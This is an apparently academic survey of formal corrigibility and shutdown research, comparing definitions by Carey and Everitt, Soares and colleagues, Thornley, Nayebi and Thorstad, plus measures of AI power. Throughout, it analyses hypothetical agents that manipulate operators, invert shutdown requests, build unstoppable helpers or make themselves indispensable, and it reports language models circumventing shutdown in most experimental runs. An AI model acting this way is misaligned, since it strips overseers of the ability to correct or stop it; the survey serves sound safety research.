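The converse of Proposition 9 fails because of that chatbot, but Carey and Everitt prove a weaker version (Theorem 10). A shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if

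- it does not always shut down,
- the system's second decision determines whether it shuts down,
- the system is uncertain about the human's values, and
- it is cautious.

The idea is that an aligned system cannot risk running when, for all it knows, shutdown would be better. If it does not know the human's values, the only safe way to find out when to shut down is to let the human make an accurate request and then follow it.

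The formal version of the uncertainty condition is much stronger than this description. It states that if there is any chance that the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then shutdown might be better *whatever* the system observes. Even the respect-and-obey chatbot violates this condition, because it knows that a user who does not ask it to stop enjoys the conversation. More generally, if the human ever asks for shutdown, the condition implies that running is a risk whatever the system observes, so a system that sometimes keeps running is not aligned. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only systems whose human never asks for shutdown, and these are trivially obedient because they have no shutdown requests to obey.

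Applying the condition to each observation separately could repair it. If an observation leaves open that the human has asked for shutdown, it must also leave open that continuing to run would be worse than shutting down. The respect-and-obey chatbot satisfies this version, but the manipulate-and-invert chatbot fails it because a request to stop shows that the user really wants it to go on. If alignment is also defined by comparing shutdown with continuing to run, an aligned system has to obey every shutdown request it receives. Carey and Everitt seem to have intended this result, but the theorem they stated is different.

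### Non-obstruction

Shutdown alignment depends on the human's actual values. In 2020, Turner proposed a test that also considers other values the human might have had. A system is *non-obstructive* if, under any of these values, the human does at least as well with the system running as with it shut down. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Dennis replied in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

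To make these conjectures precise, Carey and Everitt consider changes that replace the human's utility function and may also replace the rule by which the human makes requests. Someone who comes to like the chatbot, for example, may stop asking it to shut down. The system's policy stays the same, and it is non-obstructive for a set of changes if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after every change in the set.

Without some limit on the changes, only a system that always shuts down would pass this test. For any system that sometimes keeps running, one can imagine a person who is worse off whenever it runs but never asks it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore consider *vigilance-preserving* changes, after which the human is still vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change of this kind exactly when it combines obedience with vigilance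 (Theorem 14).

The left-to-right proof shows that vigilance and obedience still hold in the changed model. Vigilance holds by assumption. Obedience holds because it concerns what the system does under do(H = 0), which overrides the human's rule for making requests, and because the human's utility comes after the shutdown decision in the causal chain. The human therefore does at least as well in the changed model as under shutdown.

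From right to left, the proof takes a policy that lacks one of the properties and constructs a human whom it obstructs:

- If the human is not always vigilant, there is a situation in which they ought to ask for shutdown but may not, and the system may keep running. Change the human's utility function so that running in such situations costs them an amount α. For a large enough α, the average falls below what shutdown would give. The change does not affect when the human is vigilant.
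- If the human is vigilant but the system is disobedient, there is a situation in which it might ignore a request. Change the human so that they do make a request in that situation, and so that being ignored costs them α. Again, a large enough α makes the system worse than shutdown. Asking for shutdown too often does not count against vigilance, so this change preserves it as well.

The manipulate-and-invert chatbot shows that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction under these changes (Proposition 15). Suppose the user now only wants the chatbot to do as they say, but still makes requests as before. The chatbot always does the opposite, so the user gets −1. Shutting it down from outside would match the request half the time, so the user would get 0 on average. The change preserves vigilance because a user who wants the chatbot to stop still asks it to. The chatbot inferred what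 its user wanted from the conversation, but it could not respond to a user who wanted something else.

### How much of the equivalence is built in

Vigilance appears on both sides of Theorem 14, so part of the equivalence comes from the way Carey and Everitt chose the changes. If the changes could undermine vigilance, obedience would not be enough. Suppose all users come to dislike the conversation, but the half who used to enjoy it still don't ask the chatbot to stop. The respect-and-obey chatbot keeps running for them, so the average utility is −1/2, compared with 0 for shutdown. The theorem excludes this case because these users have stopped being vigilant.

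The theorem is not circular, however. Assuming vigilance, it implies that a system is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient. The definition of non-obstruction compares two expected utilities and does not mention obedience, so the theorem connects a property of the system's behaviour to a property of its effects.

This connection depends on how many different values the human might have had. If users can differ only in whether they enjoy the conversation, and their requests reflect this in the usual way, the manipulate-and-invert chatbot passes the test despite its disobedience, because it still runs for exactly the users who enjoy it. It fails the test only if some of the possible users care about something else, such as being obeyed. Turner's original definition was relative to a chosen set of goals. Someone who finds it strange to care about obedience for its own sake could leave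 that goal out of the set, and Dennis's conjecture would then fail.

The proof also relies on extreme values. Suppose the respect-and-obey chatbot has a fault and misses one shutdown request in a million. A user who would lose 10 million from a missed request gets an average of 1/2 − 5 = −4.5, which is worse than shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore regard their strict definition as justified, since any weaker requirement would leave some possible human without proper control. But if no outcome can be better than 1 or worse than −1, a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse lowers the average by at most two millionths. A nearly obedient system is therefore nearly non-obstructive for humans with bounded values, although it counts as a failure under the theorem.

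### Systems that make themselves indispensable

Non-obstruction is weaker than shutdown instructability because it does not require caution. For example, suppose a system takes over a city's electricity network and removes the manual controls. Electricity becomes more expensive under its control, which has a utility of −5 for the city, but shutting the system down would cause a blackout, which has a utility of −10. The system would obey a shutdown request, but a vigilant operator has no reason to make one. The system is therefore obedient, shutdown aligned and non-obstructive, but neither cautious nor beneficial.

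| Property | Manipulate-and-invert chatbot | Indispensable network controller |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Non-obstructive for vigilance-preserving changes | No | Yes |
| Shutdown instructable | No | No |

The example also shows how Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction differs from Turner's. Turner compared switching a system on with leaving it off from the start. If the city's utility would have been 0 without the system, switching it on lowered that utility by 5, so the system is obstructive by this standard. Carey and Everitt instead compare letting the system run with shutting it down after its first decision, by which time the manual controls are gone. Their theorem therefore settles the conjectures for their version, but obedience and vigilance would not guarantee non-obstruction with Turner's baseline.

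Caution solves this problem only on average. If shutting a system down would leave half of its users at −8 and the other half at 8, the average is 0 and the system counts as cautious, even though it may be indispensable to the first half.

### Which training objectives satisfy which definition

Carey and Everitt also examined how a system would behave under several proposed objectives. The first three each satisfy one of their definitions, but only under strong assumptions.

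| Objective | Definition it satisfies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Pursuing the task keeps the human vigilant and leaves the system able to obey; shutdown is harmless |
| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | The best policies for this objective ensure vigilance and are cautious; some obedient policy exists |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The system knows the human's values and what the human knows, and controls whether it shuts down; the human never asks for shutdown needlessly |
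| Constrained optimisation | Full shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions; the system can check them |

#### Utility indifference and causal indifference

A system that earns reward for its task has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it earns nothing more afterwards. *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, removes this reason by compensating the system. It uses one reward, R^N, for the normal task and another, R^S, that encourages the system to shut down when asked. If a shutdown request arrives, the system also receives a bonus of

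E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0].

This offsets the difference between what the agent can expect with and without a shutdown request, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. In its first decision, the agent acts as if no shutdown request could ever arrive.

This last feature can lead a system to build programs that cannot be shut down. Suppose it can build a helper program that earns 10, or one that earns 11 but cannot be shut down, and a penalty k applies whenever anything keeps running after a shutdown request. Because the bonus adds back the expected penalty, the system still gets 11 from the second helper, with or without a request, so it builds that one.

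*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the system maximise

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

The system plans for both requests, but the interventions fix the request from outside, so it cannot change how much each case counts. The unstoppable helper now scores 11 − k and the safer one scores 10, so the system chooses the safer one whenever the penalty k is greater than 1. Because the second term uses do(H = 0), a large enough penalty also produces full obedience, not just obedience to the requests that actually occur.

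Neither method gives the system a reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt describe a case in which the system gets some extra reward by manipulating the operator, which may also stop the operator from asking for shutdown when they want it. The system doesn't manipulate the operator to avoid shutdown, but it has no incentive to prevent this side effect either. Under both methods, it manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever they ask. The operator's utility is −4 when a needed request fails to arrive and −1/4 on average, which is worse than shutting down.

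The theorems supporting the two methods exclude this case by assuming that the policies the methods select keep the human vigilant. They therefore show that the methods can produce obedience, but something else has to ensure that the human stays vigilant.

#### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the system tries to maximise the human's utility but has to infer the human's values from their behaviour. In this setting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the key insight is that the robot accepts intervention only when it is unsure of its utility function and learns about it from the human's actions.

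For example, suppose the robot's plan is worth 2 or −1 to the human with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 1/2 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 1, because the plan then goes ahead only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5q, so ignoring the human is better when q exceeds 1/3. A robot that already knows what the plan is worth gains nothing from waiting. *The Oversight Game* also cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown.

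In Carey and Everitt's framework, CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, not obedience. It does not distinguish the chatbot that respects and obeys from the one that manipulates and inverts, because both achieve the highest possible expected utility, 1/2. An arbitrary choice between these equally good policies may determine which chatbot results.

Another of their examples shows how a small reward for manipulation can settle this choice. An operator wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and says which. If the system manipulates the operator, the reported number shifts by one, up in one model of the operator and down in another. (The paper's text describes the second operator as unaffected by manipulation, but the policy it calls optimal only makes sense if the report shifts down.) A CIRL system manipulates the operator and corrects for the shift it considers more likely. If it is right,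 the operator gets slightly more than 2/3. If it is wrong, it always chooses the wrong action and the operator gets −2/3, worse than the 0 from shutting down. If the system instead follows the report without manipulating the operator, the operator gets 2/3 whichever model is correct.

The system in this example has the right goal but may have the wrong model of the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers make a mistake in the goal itself. The system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes the −50 look like 54. A system with this error always chooses the risky plan. The error and the −50 outcome occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases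 are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system expects at least 2 from continuing and ignores the instruction. Carey then considered several remedies:

- **Hard-wired shutdown.** If the system has to obey, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any system that starts the risky one. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the system can carry out the risky plan without passing through a state in which shutdown is possible, the faulty version will do so, and the average is negative again.
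- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty system then shuts down, but so does the correct one, and the average is 0.
- **A simple form of utility indifference.** The system receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown state has a small cost. If avoiding it brings even a small gain, the faulty system avoids it.

The theorems about the off-switch game assume that the system has correct beliefs about the human's possible values, so these failures do not contradict them. But people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions are false. Carey therefore argues for guarantees with weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works, rather than that the system's entire reward function and all its prior beliefs are correct.

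#### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt propose letting the system maximise any reward, but only among policies that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. If such a policy exists, the one the system chooses is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. A system that could check these constraints exactly could also maximise that function directly, and would have little need for instructions except to remain non-obstructive if the human's values changed.

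Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this defeats much of the purpose, since a corrigible system should help its operators even when its utility function contains errors. They suggest approximations that do not require full knowledge of the human's values. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, and a penalty for large or irreversible effects could make the system more cautious. Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but it requires a workable definition of shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other systems may achieve nothing.

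## Corrigibility: rival lists of requirements

Shutdown instructability is one of several formal versions of corrigibility. Most of the others go back to the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, which contains two different lists of requirements. Later authors have built on one list or the other and called the result corrigibility either way.

### Two lists in one paper

Under the informal list, a corrigible agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

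The formal list concerns a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and restricts the agent's utility function U instead of its behaviour. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for the normal task, but it is a first attempt and may contain mistakes. They want to use U_N to build a U that meets five conditions.

| Informal condition | Formal condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
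| Tolerate or assist alteration and shutdown | U rewards shutting down after a button press | The formal version leaves out alteration |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | U gives no reason to prevent a press | The formal version covers only the button |
| Repair safety measures or report the fault | None | The formal list ignores broken buttons |
| Preserve control as the system changes or builds others | U favours building successors only if they obey shutdown commands | The formal version covers only shutdown |
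| None | U gives no reason to cause a press | This rules out even honest requests for shutdown |
| None | Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N | The informal list does not require usefulness |

Soares and colleagues treat the shutdown button as a small model of the wider problem and describe both lists as minimum requirements, so the lists do not compete within their paper. The confusion comes from later papers that use the same labels for different lists. David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* quotes the informal list and labels its items S1 to S4, while Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* paraphrases the formal list and labels its items S1 to S5. As a result, "S3" means repairing safety measures in Thorstad's paper and not pressing one's own shutdown button in Nayebi's, though both attribute it to Soares and colleagues. Hudson also uses the formal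 list and reports a method that meets every condition except the one on successors, which an extension of the method addresses.

### Why the formal conditions conflict

The bans on preventing and causing a press place opposite demands on the reward for shutting down. Suppose a system earns 10 from its task if nobody presses the button, and c for shutting down if someone does. The chance of a press is one half. The system can lower this chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the effort reduces its task reward to 9. It will lower the chance if c is below 7.75 and raise it if c is above 10.25. Between these values it does neither, but the range shrinks as manipulation takes less away from the task reward. If manipulation takes away almost nothing, c has to be almost exactly 10.

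Utility indifference gives a system the same expected utility whether or not its button is pressed, but Soares and colleagues found that it can still give the system a reason to press the button itself. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An indifferent system plans as if nobody will press the button. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the system expects 10 instead of 5.

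The condition on successors is also in tension with the demand to maximise U_N otherwise. Making new machinery obey shutdown commands takes time and effort, and the list does not specify how much of either an agent should spend. The amount cannot be unlimited, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

In 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. This would remove the tension because obedience would have no separate task to interfere with. The system would do useful work only because the people in charge wanted it. But the proposal drops the last item on the formal list, and the definition of corrigibility would have to specify how much checking is enough.

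Corrigibility can also conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on what a factory ends up making. If the agent should make paperclips by default but willingly switch to staples when corrected, it has to prefer each product to the other. In 2021, Turner argued that one formalisation of corrigibility is inconsistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's choices maximise some expected utility. Whether such a conflict arises depends on what counts as an outcome. In Soares and colleagues' model, utility can also depend on whether someone pressed the button. A factory agent with this kind of utility can have consistent preferences, but it may have a reason to influence whether someone corrects it.

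### Thornley: no preference about when shutdown happens

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. These requirements match the formal list except that they omit the condition on successors. Thornley calls this property *shutdownability* and notes that it is narrower than corrigibility, which also requires an agent to repair the button, accept changes to its design and keep doing so as it builds new agents.

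Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after any attempt to manipulate the button, not about whether it made the attempt. Two further theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and that more patient agents will give up more now to influence the button later.

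*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A paperclip-making agent might prefer five paperclips to four in a one-step life, but it would have no preference between any one-step life and any two-step life. This differs from indifference, because adding a paperclip to one of two such lives would make an indifferent agent prefer that life, while a POST-agent would still have no preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, which violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

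In Thornley's main example, an agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| Action | Chance of a one-step life | Paperclips if one step | Chance of a two-step life | Paperclips if two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent allows it, because it compares only lives of the same length and, for each length, gets more paperclips by allowing shutdown. The agent therefore never gives anything up to shift probability from one length of life to another, a property Thornley calls *Neutrality*. The proof assumes that competent agents do not give anything up to shift probability between options when they have no preference among them. For example, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour would not bribe the seller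 to rig a wheel that picks one.

A neutral agent never resists shutdown if resistance leaves it worse off for some length of life and no better off for any other. Thornley argues that this condition holds in almost all situations, because resistance takes resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. One exception is when the agent happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Having multiple buttons would make such an accident unlikely to matter.

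Another exception is an agent that would take surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power. In the example, it might then expect 10 paperclips from a two-step life after resisting, instead of 2. Neutrality doesn't determine whether this agent resists, but a stronger condition that Thornley uses to make agents useful does. Under that condition, the agent adds up its utility for each possible length of life and ignores how likely each length is. If a paperclip is always worth the same, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort to resist. In Thornley's version of the example, that effort raises its chance of surviving the first step from 0.1 to 0.1001.

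The word "neutrality" has a second meaning in this research. *Towards shutdownable agents* uses Thornley's definition, but Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its probability over different run lengths. The two meanings can conflict. In the table above, always allowing shutdown and always resisting it both score 0.47 bits, while choosing between them by coin toss scores the maximum of 1 bit. An agent with the highest score would resist shutdown half the time, which violates Thornley's condition. The conflict does not arise in simple grids where the agent's route fixes how long it runs, but it would matter if someone used the score in less predictable settings.

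### Nayebi: five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework and instead adds rewards for how the agent treats its overseer. An assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. Neither of them sees the whole situation. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

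1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing whether the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing a chosen set of other quantities, such as whether the power supply stays on.
5. **Task:** the ordinary usefulness of the result, between −B and B.

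The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation higher on the list. For example, if B is 1 and the mildest possible caution penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Nayebi proved that the best policy then always waits, leaves the switch alone, says only true things, incurs no caution penalty, and pursues the task only within these limits.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning the utilities. With these weights, if the learned total is never off by more than 0.01 and the assistant plans perfectly, the chance of a violation is at most 13%. The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, but even a fairly small error can make it too weak for a dangerous system.

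Nayebi also argues that no single reward can satisfy the whole formal list in a certain class of environments, and presents the five utilities as a way around this. Their weighted sum is also a single number, but it gets around the problem because it rewards waiting for approval in itself. The assistant's preferences therefore depend on how it treats the off switch, which violates the condition in Thornley's theorem that agents' preferences depend only on what happens afterwards.

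The formalisation changes some of the requirements. "Shut down when asked" becomes "wait for approval before acting", which is stricter. The ban on causing shutdown becomes weaker. Nayebi's version of the list forbids a system to cause its own shutdown, but the utilities forbid this only when the system presses the button itself or lies. In the last step of the proof, the assistant picks whichever permitted message leads to the highest task utility, given how the human will respond. If switching off would give higher task utility than going ahead, the assistant will choose true statements that make the human more likely to switch it off.

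Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and requires any new agents to inherit the same utilities, but this guarantee is much more limited. It requires that future rewards never outweigh the penalty for a violation now, so later rounds must count for much less than the present one. The extended version of the paper limits the discount factor to one third or less unless designers cap the rewards. The conditions imply a limit below 0.1, because the margin that protects caution cannot exceed the fourth weight, and the sum of the weights is more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. At such discount factors, the bound on the chance of a violation also grows more than tenfold with each added round, unless the assistant makes no errors.

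### Thorstad: shutdown only where it matters

Thorstad starts from Thornley's three conditions and changes them in three ways. A shutdown request need not involve a button. The conditions apply only in specified circumstances, since different tasks may call for different shutdown behaviour. Systems are also allowed to cause shutdown requests. Thorstad examines arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the relevant circumstances are those in which the system's actions would lead to one.

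This makes a difference for real systems. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, since replaced by newer ones, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Getting around the shutdown violates Thornley's conditions, but it does not violate Thorstad's catastrophic version, because continuing to solve maths problems would not have been catastrophic.

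Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorem describes what agents want before anyone has asked them to stop. A dog that wants to eat something it found in the street may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI system may stop because an urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, or because it cares about people's preferences and does not want to disobey. This reasoning fails for Carey's system with the sign error, which mistakes a disaster for a success. Thorstad accepts that an agent might be badly confused or indifferent to human preferences, but says that people who rely on the theorem have to argue for that assumption. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it does not show that designers can do without a safeguard for confused systems.

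Finally, Thorstad thinks POST sacrifices too much usefulness. Suppose a system can collect coins for two steps, or reach a button that gives it three more steps and access to more coins. A neutral agent in Cullen and colleagues' sense chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. POST-agents can still plan ahead. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 in the next step if it is still running. The agent adds up the results for both lengths, which gives $2 for taking the dollar now and $3 for waiting, so it waits. POST makes an agent less useful when a longer run would help, because the agent has no reason to bring one about. It doesn't resist shutdown for the same reason.

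### Cases on which the lists disagree

The table applies the five sets of requirements to five cases. "Not covered" means that the requirements do not address the case.

| Case | Soares and colleagues, informal | Soares and colleagues, formal | Thornley's three conditions | Nayebi's utilities | Thorstad's catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly urges its own shutdown to avert a disaster | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
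| Leaves successors that nobody can correct | Barred | Barred | Not covered | Barred in the version with several rounds | Not covered |
| Obeys, but withholds information | Barred if it is meant to deceive | Barred if it is meant to prevent a press | Barred if it is meant to prevent a press | Often allowed | Barred if it is meant to prevent a request |
| Obeys a mistaken request to stop harmless work | Required | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
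| Leaves a broken shutdown button as it is | Barred, unless it reports the fault | Not covered | Not covered | Favoured | Not covered |

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a system to urge its own shutdown, so this dispute is about the concept of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues worry that a system that wants to shut down, but cannot press its own button, might do harm to provoke its programmers into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends building systems that want to shut down, because one that escaped human control and reached its off button would press it and do no further harm. Goldstein and Robinson consider the risk of manipulation less serious. Neither position requires banning honest warnings, and a condition that barred only threats, lies and deliberate harm would answer the worry Soares and colleagues raise.

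Disagreement about successors is mainly over the scope of the problem. Thorstad explicitly sets the issue aside, and so does Thornley in defining shutdownability. Thornley does argue that agents will usually make helpers by copying themselves, and that the copies will be neutral too. Making a capable helper that is not neutral would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. But this is a prediction about how hard such helpers would be to make. If an unstoppable helper made more paperclips than an obedient one, a neutral agent would favour building it, because Neutrality concerns only the length of the agent's own life.

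Whether a definition of corrigibility permits withholding information depends largely on modelling assumptions. Nayebi's truthfulness utility covers only what the assistant says, so staying silent satisfies it. In the extended version, Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial facts, and relies on the caution penalty to prevent irreversible harm. That works only if the penalty covers the relevant harm. Suppose a plan would use up the user's savings, and neither the task utility nor the caution penalty takes money into account. The assistant can then get approval by truthfully describing the plan's benefits and leaving out its price.

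The disagreement over mistaken requests is again about scope, since Thorstad's catastrophic version applies only where a catastrophe threatens. Malicious requests raise the separate problem of whose requests count. Soares and colleagues' informal list mentions only the programmers. Their formal list and Thornley's conditions refer to a button, which a thief could press. Thornley defines a shutdownable agent as one that shuts down when "we want it to", and a button achieves this only if the right people control it.

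The broken-button case involves both scope and modelling. Thornley deliberately leaves repairs out of shutdownability. Nayebi's switch-access utility penalises any change in whether the switch works, so it penalises fixing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. The formula is meant to stop an assistant from going to extremes to make itself easier to switch off. Penalising only damage would achieve the same thing without discouraging repairs.

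### Proofs that connect the proposals

Nayebi proves that if an assistant maximises the five utilities, the human is vigilant, and shutdown is harmless on average, then the assistant is shutdown instructable and therefore benefits the human on average.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes vigilance. In one of Nayebi's examples, an overseer who approves everything approves a plan with a utility of −2, although switching off has a utility of −1. The assistant meets every single-round condition on the formal list, yet the resulting utility is −2. The proof also needs a working off switch, because a system that waits for an answer is not obeying if the answer has no effect. The converse fails, since a shutdown instructable system may lie as long as the human still asks for shutdown whenever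 necessary.

No published proof seems to connect Thornley's conditions with shutdown instructability, or with the proposals of Nayebi, Harms or Thorstad. Neutrality and shutdown instructability can require opposite actions. Suppose a paperclip agent's plan will flood a town, and its operators don't know this. If the agent warns them, it will make one fewer paperclip, and the chance of shutdown after the first step will rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For each length of life, the agent makes more paperclips if it says nothing, so a neutral agent stays silent, though it might still shut down as soon as anyone asked. But a shutdown instructable agent has to make sure that the operators ask, so it has to warn them if that is the only way to get them to ask. The two requirements are compatible here only if the agent gives enough weight to keeping people informed when it compares lives of the same length.

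## Power: where all measures agree and where they part

Shutdown ends a system's ability to pursue its goals, so researchers who study corrigibility also study power. They ask how much power an AI system has, whether it will tend to seek more, and how much the people around it keep. The answers depend on how they measure power. Some of the main measures are based on the ability to achieve many different goals, and others on the ability to affect the future, whatever one's goals are.

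### Three measures

Turner and colleagues start from an MDP and a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each reward function R, let V*_R(s) be the highest expected discounted total that any policy can earn from state s. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining reward into an average per step. Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two such states has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

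Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005. It leaves rewards out entirely. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, restate it as

E_H(s) = max_p I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s).

The A terms are the agent's next H actions, and S_H is the state that follows them. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions p over those actions. If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach any of eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

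Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure of human power for an AI system to increase. For a person h in state s it is

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ.

A goal g is a set of states that the person might want to reach, and V_h(s, g) is the probability that they reach it when they try. It accounts for the person's habits and mistakes, and for what other people and the AI system will do. Someone who can achieve any one of k separate goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Raising each probability to an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses with four different results gives 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

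Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the form of this measure from axioms. One axiom treats all goals alike, another requires a preference for reliability, and a third makes total power across two independent situations the sum of the power in each. Together with a few technical conditions, these axioms lead to the logarithm and to an exponent above 1. They don't determine its exact value, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

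### An order without weights

POWER needs a distribution over rewards, and the human-power measure needs a list of goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a comparison that needs neither. Each policy produces a future, which can be summarised by the share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Let F(s) be the set of futures an agent can bring about from state s. State x is at least as powerful as state y if F(x) contains F(y). Equivalently, for every utility function, the best achievable value from x is at least as high as from y.

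This order is partial. A rich person who cannot leave home and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other. Oberman points out that measures can disagree only about such pairs, as long as they respect inclusion, meaning they never fall when the set of futures grows. If the order does rank a pair, two such measures cannot rank it in opposite ways, though one may show a tie where the other shows a difference.

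Taken literally, however, the order never ranks two different states of an MDP, x and y. Every future from x begins in x. If a utility function is 0 in x and 1 everywhere else, an agent that starts in x loses utility immediately. An agent that starts elsewhere loses it only if it later reaches x, and discounting makes that loss smaller. Every other state, including y, therefore has a higher value than x under this utility function. Swapping x and y gives a utility function under which x has a higher value than y, so neither state's set of futures contains the other's.

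POWER solves this by dropping the first moment. A state then ranks above another if it offers all the same moves and some more. It does not necessarily rank above a state that it leads to, because the agent gets the second state's options one step late. As the agent becomes more patient (γ approaches 1), delays and the first moment matter less and less, and in the limit every state is at least as powerful as any state that the agent can be sure of reaching from it.

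### Certainty or variety

The table gives new calculations for four positions from which a person makes one move and then keeps the outcome. There are four possible outcomes. POWER uses independent uniform rewards, and W treats each outcome as a separate goal.

| Position | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | W with ζ = 1 | W with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full choice: any of the four outcomes for certain | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
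| A: either of two outcomes for certain | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: four actions, each hitting its own outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the others with 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 0.97 |
| Lottery: four equally likely outcomes and no control | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Once the first moment is gone, full choice ranks above the other three positions. B ranks above the lottery, because a person in B can reproduce the lottery by choosing an action at random. All the measures are consistent with these rankings.

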